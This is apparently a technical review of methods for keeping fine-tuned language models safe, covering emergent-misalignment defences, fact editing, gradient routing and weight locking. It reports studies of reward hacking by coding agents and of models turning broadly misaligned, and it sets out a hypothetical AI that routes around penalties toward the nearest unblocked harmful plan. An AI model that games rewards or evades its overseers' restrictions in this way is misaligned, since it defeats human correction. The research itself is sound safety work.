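| Qwen-8B, science | 23.7 / 6.8 | 77.7 / 5.7 | 75.9 / 9.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 |

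In the first row, the safest version of Safe LoRA achieved only 17% of ordinary LoRA's accuracy gain. The most accurate version achieved nearly all of the gain and was almost as safe, so reporting only the safest version would greatly overstate how much accuracy the method has to lose. In the last row, both versions of Safe LoRA were less accurate and less safe than ordinary LoRA.

A loss of capability can also be mistaken for a loss of safety. Some models fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions went on to answer harmful requests with a single letter. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. It classified 48.7% of replies from the most accurate Qwen-4B model trained this way as harmful, compared with 27.0% before fine-tuning. Tests that count any reply without a refusal phrase as compliance, such as the one Wei and colleagues used,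 have the same weakness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the perplexity of replies to safety prompts, which tends to be high when the text is incoherent.

Their results also depended on the safety test and the training length. After maths training, Llama-8B was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Harmful replies generally became more common in the first two passes through the data and less common later. A comparison that stops early may therefore test the models when they are least safe. The ASCENT experiments, for example, lasted about two and a half passes.

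### When the new task is itself harmful

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites an explanation that closely matches the idea of a shortcut, namely that becoming bad in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming bad in only one area.

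They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, and compared several defences:

- a KL penalty computed on the training data
- a penalty on the squared distance between the model's activations and those of the original model
- a "persona vector", which adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that the weights have no need to move that way
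- an "inoculation prompt", which has the same purpose and tells the model during training that it is an evil assistant
- ordinary instruction examples mixed into the data, either chosen at random or selected because deliberately misaligned models predict them much worse than the aligned model does

They also trained the model on arithmetic in which the usual symbols have new meanings, to see whether each defence stops the model from learning something unfamiliar but harmless. The first two columns of results are averages over the four harmful datasets.

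| Defence | Misaligned replies to general questions (%) | Bad behaviour in the trained area (%) | Accuracy on redefined arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 37.7 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| Activation distance penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 37.7 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 39.2 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| Random examples, 5% | 2.2 | 35.5 | 38.2 |
| Selected examples, 5% | 1.0 | 36.3 | 38.5 |

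The second column matters because a good defence should stop the behaviour from spreading without preventing the model from learning what the data teaches. The KL penalty stopped most of the spread, but it also halved what the model learned from the data and prevented it from learning the new arithmetic at all. It did not hurt learning on questions in Faroese, a language the model hardly knew, where accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The persona vector did well in supervised training but failed in reinforcement learning on maths, where it left a smaller model at 38.3% accuracy, compared with 66.3% before training and 90.7% after ordinary training.

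Selected examples gave the best overall balance without restricting the updates. They left more incoherent replies (13.4% on average) than the KL penalty (1.3%) or the persona vector (4.1%), but fewer than training with no defence (18.1%). Most of these scores come from single runs.

Kaczér and colleagues did not test freezing or projection, but Kim and colleagues compared WSR-Tune with SafeInstr, which mixes safety examples into harmless task data. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, compliance was 13.6% with SafeInstr and 6.9% with WSR-Tune, at similar accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were closer, at 6.2% and 5.6%. Combining the two methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat gave 9.5%, which was better than SafeInstr alone but worse than WSR-Tune alone.

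## Editing facts: when a narrow edit is itself a shortcut

The defences in the previous section restrict a training run that could otherwise change every weight. Model editing changes only one or a few weight matrices to correct a single fact. If a narrow update were enough to rule out shortcuts, an edited fact should behave like any other fact the model knows.

### Finding where a model recalls a fact

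Most editing methods are "locate-then-edit" methods, which first look for the place where the model recalls the fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, do this with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every activation.
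2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the last run, they keep the noise but restore one activation to its clean value.

The probability's recovery in the last run measures how much that activation matters. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15 on the last token of the subject (a token is a word or part of one) recovered 8.7 points. At that position, restoring a feed-forward layer's output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for an attention layer's output. Meng and colleagues infer that middle feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about a subject when processing the last token of its name, and that attention later carries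 the result to the end of the sentence.

### Treating a weight matrix as a lookup table

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second of the two matrices in one feed-forward layer. It treats this matrix, W, as a lookup table. The vector that enters W is a key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. An edit has three steps:

1. Compute the key k₁ by averaging the vectors that enter W at the subject's last token, over short random texts that end with the subject's name.
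2. Use gradient descent to find a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A KL penalty on the prompt "[subject] is a" discourages other changes to how the model describes the subject.
3. Change W so that k₁ retrieves v₁, while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The last step needs no training. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of other facts, and V₀ their values. ROME looks for the change Δ that solves

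minimize ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² subject to (W + Δ)k₁ = v₁

With r = v₁ − Wk₁ and C = K₀K₀ᵀ, the solution is

Δ = r k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

Multiplying Δ by k₁ gives exactly r, so the edit stores the new fact perfectly. The factor C⁻¹ makes the change smaller in directions that many other keys use.

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, edits thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, MEMIT replaces ROME's exact condition with a second squared error:

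minimize ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

K₁ and V₁ hold the keys and values of all the new facts. Setting the derivative to zero and using WK₀ = V₀ gives

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

After MEMIT made 10,000 edits to the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the model produced the new answer 96.7% of the time. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it did so only 21.0% of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 27.0% to 0.9%.

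### Protecting other facts with a null space

In MEMIT's objective, the old and new facts compete. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, remove the competition by requiring ΔK₀ = 0, so that every old key retrieves exactly what it did before. They decompose K₀K₀ᵀ by SVD, keep only the directions whose strength is zero (the null space), and store these as the columns of Û. The matrix P = ÛÛᵀ then turns every old key into zero, and any update of the form ΔP leaves the old outputs alone. This is the input side of the two-sided projection described earlier. The edit solves

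minimize ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits, which the last term protects with a penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update

ΔP = R K₁ᵀP (K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

For a first edit to a single fact, this simplifies to r(Pk₁)ᵀ / (1 + ‖Pk₁‖²).

Suppose W has two inputs and one output, with W = (2, 1). The protected key (1, 0) retrieves 2. The key to edit, (1, 1), retrieves 3, and we want it to retrieve 5. The null space of the protected key is the second coordinate axis, so P keeps the second entry of any vector and sets the first to zero.

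| Edit | W | Edited key (1, 1) | Protected key (1, 0) | Another key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Smallest change that works | (3, 2) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Smallest change in the null space | (2, 3) | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The projected edit leaves the protected key's output at 2. It also moves the unprotected third key's output twice as far as the unprojected edit does, because the whole change must go through the second weight. The table omits the penalty ‖ΔP‖², which would stop this edit halfway, at an output of 4. In general, the penalty leaves a fraction 1/(1 + ‖Pk₁‖²) of the change undone, which is small when k₁ has a large component in the null space.

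MEMIT would produce the same projected edit here, since one update can satisfy both keys exactly. The methods differ when there are too many keys for one update to satisfy exactly. Fang and colleagues estimate K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. Those facts use almost every direction at least slightly, so they treat strengths below 0.01 as zero. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only keys like those in the sample.

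After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But the model's score on questions about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores. They also found that performance held up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000, and that the benefits were uneven on newer models. Large numbers of edits weakened general ability and refusals.

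### Two sentences with the same key

None of this protection covers the edited fact itself. In most language models, each token can use information only from the tokens before it. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason editing methods write to the last token of the subject, the first position where the model has read the whole name. For the same reason, that position carries no information about the text after it.

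The prompts "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" are identical up to "Darrieux", so they produce the same key at that token, and the edited matrix writes the same new value into both. Only the later computation, which the edit did not adjust, can make the answers differ. AlphaEdit cannot help, because the negated prompt uses the same key whose value the edit is meant to change. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes a broader form of this problem, in which methods centred on the subject struggle with edits that share a subject but concern different relations or contexts.

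### The negation and true/false tests

In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu and colleagues tested whether edited models give different answers to such sentences. They applied nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, to Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made 2,000 edits on each of four datasets, in batches of 100. They counted how often the model gave the new answer to the plain query and to its negation, for which the new answer is wrong. In a separate test, they turned each new fact into a statement and asked the model whether it was true or false. The table shows the results for AlphaEdit in per cent.

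| Dataset | Llama: plain | Llama: negated | Llama: true/false | Qwen: plain | Qwen: negated | Qwen: true/false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Counterfact | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 | 86.0 | 63.4 | 31.2 |
| ZsRE | 94.2 | 87.5 | 70.9 | 82.4 | 71.8 | 47.3 |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4 | 4.2 | 65.8 | 42.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| MQuAKE | 91.4 | 53.4 | 33.5 | 14.2 | not given | 16.8 |

On Multi-Counterfact, the edited Llama model gave the new answer to 95.6% of plain queries and to 73.1% of negated ones. The other methods did about as badly. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets.

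Wiki-Counterfact does not fit that conclusion. The Llama model gave the new answer to only 4.2% of negated queries after AlphaEdit, and to at most 8.2% after any other method. The paper says these rates are usually higher than on the other datasets, but its tables show the opposite. The low rates do not prove that the edited models handle negation well, because the new answer was still more likely than the old one on 78.2% of the negated queries. The model must often have continued with some third word, and the low rates count that as a success even if the word has nothing to do with the fact.

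The true/false scores are also hard to interpret, because Liu and colleagues left out every statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, and any it had not answered with "true" or "false" before the edit. An unedited model would therefore score zero, so Qwen's 31.2% on Multi-Counterfact is not comparable to the 50% expected from guessing. It means the edits changed roughly a third of the verdicts they needed to change, still far below the 86.0% success rate on plain queries.

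Some of that gap may come from the prompt. The true/false test puts a long instruction before the statement, and all the text before the subject affects the subject's key. AlphaEdit may therefore have written the new value under a key that the test prompt does not quite reproduce. Asking the plain query after the same instruction would show how much this matters. The drop did not occur for the Llama model on Wiki-Counterfact, where its true/false accuracy was at least as high as its success on plain queries.

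### How unedited models handle negation

A model's failure on negated queries is evidence of a bad edit only if the model handles negation well for unedited facts. Liu and colleagues report no such baseline, and there seems to be no published reply that supplies one. The closest evidence suggests that the baseline would be poor.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight unedited models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?". Models that answered the first question correctly gave the same answer to the second in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the Llama model that Liu and colleagues edited, repeated its answer in 56.7% of cases on one set of factual questions and 86.5% on another. The 73.1% for edited facts falls between the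 two, so much of the failure could have been there before the edit. The prompts and the exact models differ, however, so this comparison does not show that editing has no effect on negation.

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used unfinished sentences, which are closer to the editing tests. Given two candidate endings, Llama-3.1 preferred the right one in 95.2% of plain sentences but only 50.5% of negated ones. Adding the negation moved its preference in the right direction 97.4% of the time, but often not far enough. The paper traced part of the problem to attention in later layers, which promotes words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Switching off attention from a well-chosen layer onwards raised accuracy on negated sentences to 67.8%, and an edit relies on these same layers to tell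 "is" from "is not".

Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident in it. Editing pushes the probability of the new answer close to 1, so a model might handle negation worse for an edited fact than for an average one only because it is more certain of the edited fact. To isolate the effect of editing, researchers would have to compare edited and unedited facts in the same model, on the same prompts and at the same confidence.

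### Editing with the negated sentence

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence of a shortcut. They reversed the procedure by editing the model with negated sentences, making "English" the desired continuation of "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", and then testing it on the same prompt without "not". On Multi-Counterfact, Llama edited with AlphaEdit answered "English" in 83.0% of such cases, although the edit didn't include the claim that English was her mother language. On Wiki-Counterfact, the figure was 36.2%.

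The test query contains no negation, so poor handling of negation at test time cannot explain these answers. The unedited model would also rarely give them. Fang and colleagues found that before editing, Llama 3 preferred the new answer to the old one for only 7.9% of plain prompts in CounterFact. After edits made with negated sentences, Llama preferred the new answer for 95.4% of plain queries in Multi-Counterfact, by the same measure.

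The model's trouble with negation probably contributes at an earlier stage. An editor searches for a value that makes "English" likely after "is not". If "not" has little effect on the model's predictions, the easiest value to find is one that makes "English" likely after the subject in general. That value is a shortcut, even though the weakness it relies on predates the edit.

There is little evidence so far that the obvious remedy, adding negative examples, works. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) used AlphaEdit to write negated statements into models, which slightly improved their handling of negated text but did not solve the problem. Yoon and colleagues instead fine-tuned models with a loss that requires a larger change under negation when the model is more confident in its original answer. This reduced repeated answers and damaged general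 ability less than standard fine-tuning did. However, the method improves how models handle negation in general, and nobody has yet shown that edits made to a model trained this way would hold up better.

Studies that don't use negation have also found shallow edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues measured a 38.5% success rate for single edits in more realistic question answering, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues found that edited models with near-perfect scores on the usual tests still tend to produce the original fact. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses the term "epistemic dissonance" for cases in which an edited model states the new fact, then denies it and never returns to it.

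### Whether locating a fact shows where to edit it

An earlier result helps explain why the old fact survives. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption behind locate-then-edit methods, that the best place to change a fact is where causal tracing finds it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to edit each one at various layers.

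Tracing did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, which ROME uses by default, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger traces there (a correlation of −0.13), and the two were almost unrelated at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

A weakness of this comparison is that ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Layer choice explained much less of the variation in those tests (58.5% on average), and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

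Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. Such an edit need not remove the old fact, much as a suppressor can hide knowledge without erasing it. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor found where the fact is stored. They still see some value in tracing, which helped to identify the subject's last token as a good position for edits, and ROME does work better there than at other tokens. They also caution that they tested short English prompts on models of at most 6 billion parameters.

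### When a restriction rules out the intended change

Liu and colleagues attribute the shortcut to the narrowness of editing, but all nine of their methods are narrow, so they did not test whether a wider update would do better. A small model helps separate the effect of the restriction from the effect of the training data. Let s be the strength of the link between a subject and the new answer, and let n be the fraction of that link that remains when the sentence contains "not". The answer's score is s in the plain sentence and n × s in the negated one. At the start, s is 0, and n is 0.75 because the model handles negation badly. We want a score of 4 in the plain sentence and 0 in the negated one, and we train on squared error.

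| Training sentences | What training may change | Plain score (target 4) | Negated score (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain only | s | 4 | 3 |
| Plain only | s and n | 4 | 3 |
| Plain and negated | s | 2.56 | 1.92 |
| Plain and negated | s and n | 4 | 0 |

If the data contains only plain sentences, letting the optimizer change n makes no difference, because nothing in the objective rewards changing it. If the data also contains the negated sentence but the optimizer can change only s, no value of s fits both kinds of sentence, and training settles on a compromise that fits neither. Only the setup in the last row works, and it requires both the negated sentence in the data and an optimizer that can change n.

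A real edit is less constrained than this example, because the value it writes has thousands of entries and later layers may respond to some of them differently after "not". Still, the example shows how a restriction can produce a shortcut. In the earlier sections, a good restriction blocked something that the shortcut needed and the intended change did not. Locate-then-edit methods do the reverse if the intended change depends on how later layers use a fact. They allow changes in the one place where it is easy to link a subject to an answer, and freeze the parts that decide when the answer applies.

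Training on many documents is a broader alternative to a narrow edit. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares AlphaEdit with fine-tuning on generated news articles, textbooks and academic papers that all take the new fact for granted. The fact then appears in many contexts, and the optimizer is not tied to one token. This method has its own shortcut, which is to mention the new fact everywhere. Without extra precautions in preparing the training data, the fine-tuned model tended to bring up the fact in reply to unrelated questions.

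## Deciding during training where a capability is stored

Unlearning and editing start with a finished model, so engineers first have to find where training stored the knowledge. However, causal tracing poorly predicted where an edit would work. Developers who train a model themselves can instead choose where a capability is stored. They set aside a region of the network, train the unwanted capability into it, and delete the region after training.

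### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Gradient Routing*. Ordinary freezing holds the same weights fixed for all data, while gradient routing sets which parts of the network may learn from each example, or even each word.

They do this with a mask on a layer's activations. If a is the list of activations and m is a list of 0s and 1s chosen for the current example, they replace a with

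m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

The stop-gradient operation, stop(a), returns a, but the software treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The two terms add up to a, so the model's output does not change. Where m is 0, no gradient passes back through the activation to the weights that produced it, so the example cannot change those weights by that path.

The original version of gradient routing masks gradients at activations, but the weights that read a masked activation still receive a gradient because they lie between it and the loss. The masking also distorts the gradients of earlier layers. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems with selective gradient masking, which computes every gradient normally and then sets the gradients of the protected weights to zero. In the paper's test on Wikipedia, a model trained with the original version finished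 with about the same losses as a model trained with a simple data filter had reached a fifth of the way through training.

### One routed training step

Selective gradient masking divides each layer into a large retain region and a small forget region. Suppose each region has one weight for a general fact and one for a biology fact. The model's answer about a fact is the sum of the two regions' weights for that fact. The correct answer is 4 for both facts, and all weights start at 0. The table shows three consecutive updates with squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. The top row shows the weights for the general fact, and the other two rows show the weights for the biology fact.

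| Training example | Active regions | Gradient for retain weight | Gradient for forget weight | Retain weight afterwards | Forget weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, labelled | Retain | −8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Biology, labelled | Both | −8, replaced by 0 | −8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Biology, unlabelled | Both | −6.4 | −6.4 | 0.64 | 1.44 |

Switching off the forget region on text labelled as general trains the retain region to work alone, as it must after the forget region is deleted. Text without a reliable label updates both regions as usual.

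### Why unlabelled examples may end up in the same region

Routing is useful mainly when some harmful documents are unlabelled. If developers could label them all, they could leave them out of training. In the example, training on unlabelled biology text updates both regions, but the updates are smaller because the forget region has already learned part of the answer. If labelled and unlabelled biology examples keep alternating, training ends with 1.23 in the retain region and 2.77 in the forget region, so deleting the forget region removes 69% of the knowledge. Filtering out only the labelled examples would leave all of it in the model.

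Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their account, the forget region develops features that also help predict related text. These features reduce the errors on unlabelled examples, which leaves a weaker training signal for the rest of the network to learn the same thing. Absorption therefore requires the forget region to be active when the model processes unlabelled text. They found no absorption in DEMix, an older design that activates only one specialized module per layer at a time.

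They tested absorption with a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Whenever some of those stories were unlabeled, routing removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse on other stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best.

In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream, and words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" became aligned with that dimension too. This is weaker evidence, since words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors in any language model.

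Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge leaks into the retain region. They trained models on the same stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. When 20% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, their largest model (64 million parameters) trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, 0.7% as many. Larger models had less leakage at every tested share of unlabelled text.

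These figures may be too optimistic. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the knowledge survives. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main results but not in their leakage measurements. Spanish is also easier to separate from English than hazardous biology is from ordinary biology.

They then looked for absorption in the gradients. Without masking, Spanish text changed the forget region much more than English text did, but the retain region received updates of similar size from both languages, slightly larger from English. If the retain region really learns so little from unlabelled Spanish, the size of an update must be a poor measure of what the region learns from it, and they suggest that the update's direction matters too. Ward and colleagues found no strong separation of this kind in exploratory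 experiments with reinforcement learning.

Two larger experiments support the practical benefit but do not establish its cause. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 800 million parameters with labels on only half the data. They measured how much knowledge of a removed subject remained as the fraction of ordinary training that would give the same loss. That fraction was 0.60 with routing and 0.85 with filtering.

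Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of coding agents, half of which contained reward hacks, and labelled only a fifth of the hacks. When they told the model trained with routing to cheat on 99 new tasks, it cheated on none of them. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data both cheated on about 30%, and a control trained without routing cheated on about 80%. Absorption alone cannot explain why the routed model cheated less than the one trained on perfectly filtered data. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods, including the control, had similarly low hacking rates. Each result comes from a single training run.

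### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In their main test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with 3.7% of the text labelled as biology. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. They compared this method with two data filters: a weak one that removed the biology articles, and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

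The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. A high number is good for biology and bad for everything else. A negative number means the model did better than the ordinary one.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

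The filtered models gained general knowledge because they spent the saved training steps on other articles. Masking reduces general knowledge by as much as training with about 5% less compute would (the paper also gives 6%), and it reduces knowledge of neighbouring subjects considerably more. Shilov and colleagues argue that masking gives the best trade-off because it leaves the least biology knowledge at any given level of other knowledge. But the weak filter removes nearly as much biology knowledge and harms knowledge of neighbouring subjects far less. The researchers concede that filtering might be practical in this setting, but expect it to work less well for frontier models, which could learn a dangerous subject from the few documents a filter misses.

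To see whether the knowledge was gone, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until it matched the ordinary model on biology. The model treated with RMU after training needed 13 million biology tokens, the weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models needed 92 million each. Compared with filtered models at the same general loss, the masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, though its biology performance improved faster at first. Masking therefore resists relearning about as well as filtering, and both do much better than RMU.

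### Several removable modules in one model

Roland and colleagues add a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer, so that developers can train one model and switch subjects on or off for different users. They tested virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a subject gave results close to those of a separate model trained without it. Filtering the training data instead would require a separate run for each of the five versions they tested.

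A simpler approach is to train a model on filtered text, freeze it, and add a LoRA adapter for each subject. This did about as well as routing when all the data had labels. Routing did better when half the labels were missing or when several subjects were switched on at once, because the adapters then interfered with one another. Even routing doesn't fully isolate a subject. In the 800-million-parameter models, labelled text on a sensitive subject also updated the shared weights half the time, which helps the model learn the subject but isolates it less.

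### Suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining

*DETER*, by Glarou and Jaggi (2026), combines filtering with repeated unlearning during pretraining, without setting any region aside. A classifier ranks educational web pages by medical content, and ordinary training omits the top 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary steps, the optimizer takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical quarter of the removed text.

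They then fine-tuned each model on medical research articles from PubMed and counted how many tokens it needed to match the PubMed loss of an unfiltered model. The table covers their largest models, which have 1.03 billion parameters. The middle columns show how much higher the loss on correct answers was than the unfiltered model's. Token filtering hides individual medical words as well as whole documents' worth of medical passages.

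| Method | General questions | Biology questions | Medical questions | PubMed tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.03 | 0.44 | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 0.12 | 1.01 | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.16 | 1.13 | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | 0.16 | 0.59 | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

DETER made the capability twenty times as hard to recover as filtering did, up from three times in models of 113 million parameters. It also harmed biology performance less than token filtering or RMU did. RMU looked stronger on medical questions before fine-tuning but was much easier to undo, so the retraining test is needed here too.

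Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of what the model read in pretraining, so anyone who can fine-tune the model can train it on enough tokens to recover the loss. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned it for longer, its results on medical questions converged with those of the token-filtered model. Some of the early resistance may therefore come from the time needed to undo the suppression rather than from a lasting difficulty in learning medicine.

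These recovery figures cannot be compared with those from the Wikipedia test, where a filtered model needed 85 million tokens. The unfiltered model in the medical test had learned from web pages, so some of the quick recovery on PubMed probably came from adjusting to the style of research articles.

Gradient ascent is also the objective that tends to produce suppressors in finished models. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that without filtering, a large model might have room to both keep its medical knowledge and suppress it. Another of their experiments shows that a high loss can be misleading. They normally keep separate running averages for the ordinary and suppression steps. When they trained a small model with shared averages, its PubMed loss rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, but nearly all the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Its resistance was no greater,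 and its loss on biology rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. They have not compared DETER with selective gradient masking.

### Limiting someone else's optimizer

Once developers release a model's weights, they no longer control the optimizer. In May 2026, Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues proposed a way to make fine-tuning require more memory or computation for everyone else, in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*. A computer running a network can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, but during training it must store or recompute them because the gradients depend on them. To increase the number of these activations, the researchers replaced each feed-forward layer of Qwen3-0.6B with a stack of over 140 very thin layers, and trained the stack to compute nearly the same function with about the same number of weights.

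The locked model's MMLU score fell from 40.3% to 36.8%. In fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, it needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the original model needed to reach the same loss. Because the locked model also had to recompute activations, it needed at least 6.4 times as much computation. It never reached the original model's best loss.

This kind of lock does not remove any knowledge, and it hinders harmless fine-tuning as much as harmful fine-tuning. An attacker can also train ordinary layers to imitate the thin ones. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that this takes about as many resources as locking the model did, but one person could do it once and share the result.

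*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to block learning only in chosen subjects. The method briefly trains the model on related material to find the neurons that begin to activate, then pushes their inputs so far below zero that later training receives almost no gradient through them.

### What developers must know in advance

Routing can remove only what developers thought to route. To test a different subject, military history and warfare, Shilov and colleagues had to train another model. Routing also does not work well if it starts after the model has learned the knowledge to be removed. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) added removable modules to a model that already had hazardous knowledge and masked gradients in the same way. After the modules were deleted, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, because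 masking keeps new knowledge out of the old weights but does not remove what they already contain. The paper had to add other mechanisms to move that knowledge.

Developers also need labels, and accurate ones are expensive. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. Routing tolerates missed documents better than filtering does, but harmless documents that the classifier flags by mistake still train mainly the region that developers will delete. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* tried to replace most labels with directions computed from synthetic pairs of examples, but did not succeed in realistic settings.

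The hardest problem is knowledge that harmless and harmful subjects share. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology-related words, including "virus" and "DNA", to a small region of a model with 700 million parameters. Deleting that region initially raised the loss more on general text (1.94) than on hazardous biology text (1.69). A short repair on general text fixed most of the unwanted damage. After they also retrained the model on two hazardous documents, its loss was still higher than before deletion, by 0.18 on hazardous text and 0.03 on general text. This is evidence of some separation, but two documents are a weak test. Roland and colleagues think that no method may be able to cleanly separate subjects that overlap heavily.

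Strict separation can also weaken the version meant for trusted users. Before deletion, Shilov and colleagues' masked Wikipedia model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. Looser masking raised this to 70%, but deletion then removed less of the biology knowledge. Anthropic, the AI company that worked with Roland and colleagues on removable modules, calls those results preliminary. It has not used the method in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

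## Testing whether a shortcut is closed or has moved

Gradient routing can remove only subjects that developers thought to label, and the other restrictions close only shortcuts that someone has identified. An optimizer that loses one shortcut may find another, and the training score can look just as good. Engineers can partly judge in advance how likely this is, and they can test for it after training.

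### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from a reference website on AI alignment, gives a general argument for expecting a shortcut to move when it is blocked. Suppose programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. If the programmers add a large penalty for that, the AI's best plan is to give people cocaine. If they penalize every prohibited drug, its best plan is to research a new one. If they penalize it for giving anyone any psychoactive drug, its best plan is to pay people to administer the drugs. None of these penalties changes the AI's underlying goal, so its best remaining plan is often the permitted one most similar to the banned one.

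The argument has three preconditions. The AI must be searching for anything that meets some criterion, so that the criterion that favoured the banned plan also favours similar ones. There must be too many similar plans for anyone to list, unlike in tic-tac-toe, where a person can check every square. And the programmers must be unable to state exactly what they want. Chess programs don't meet this last condition and don't need endless patches, because the rules define a win exactly.

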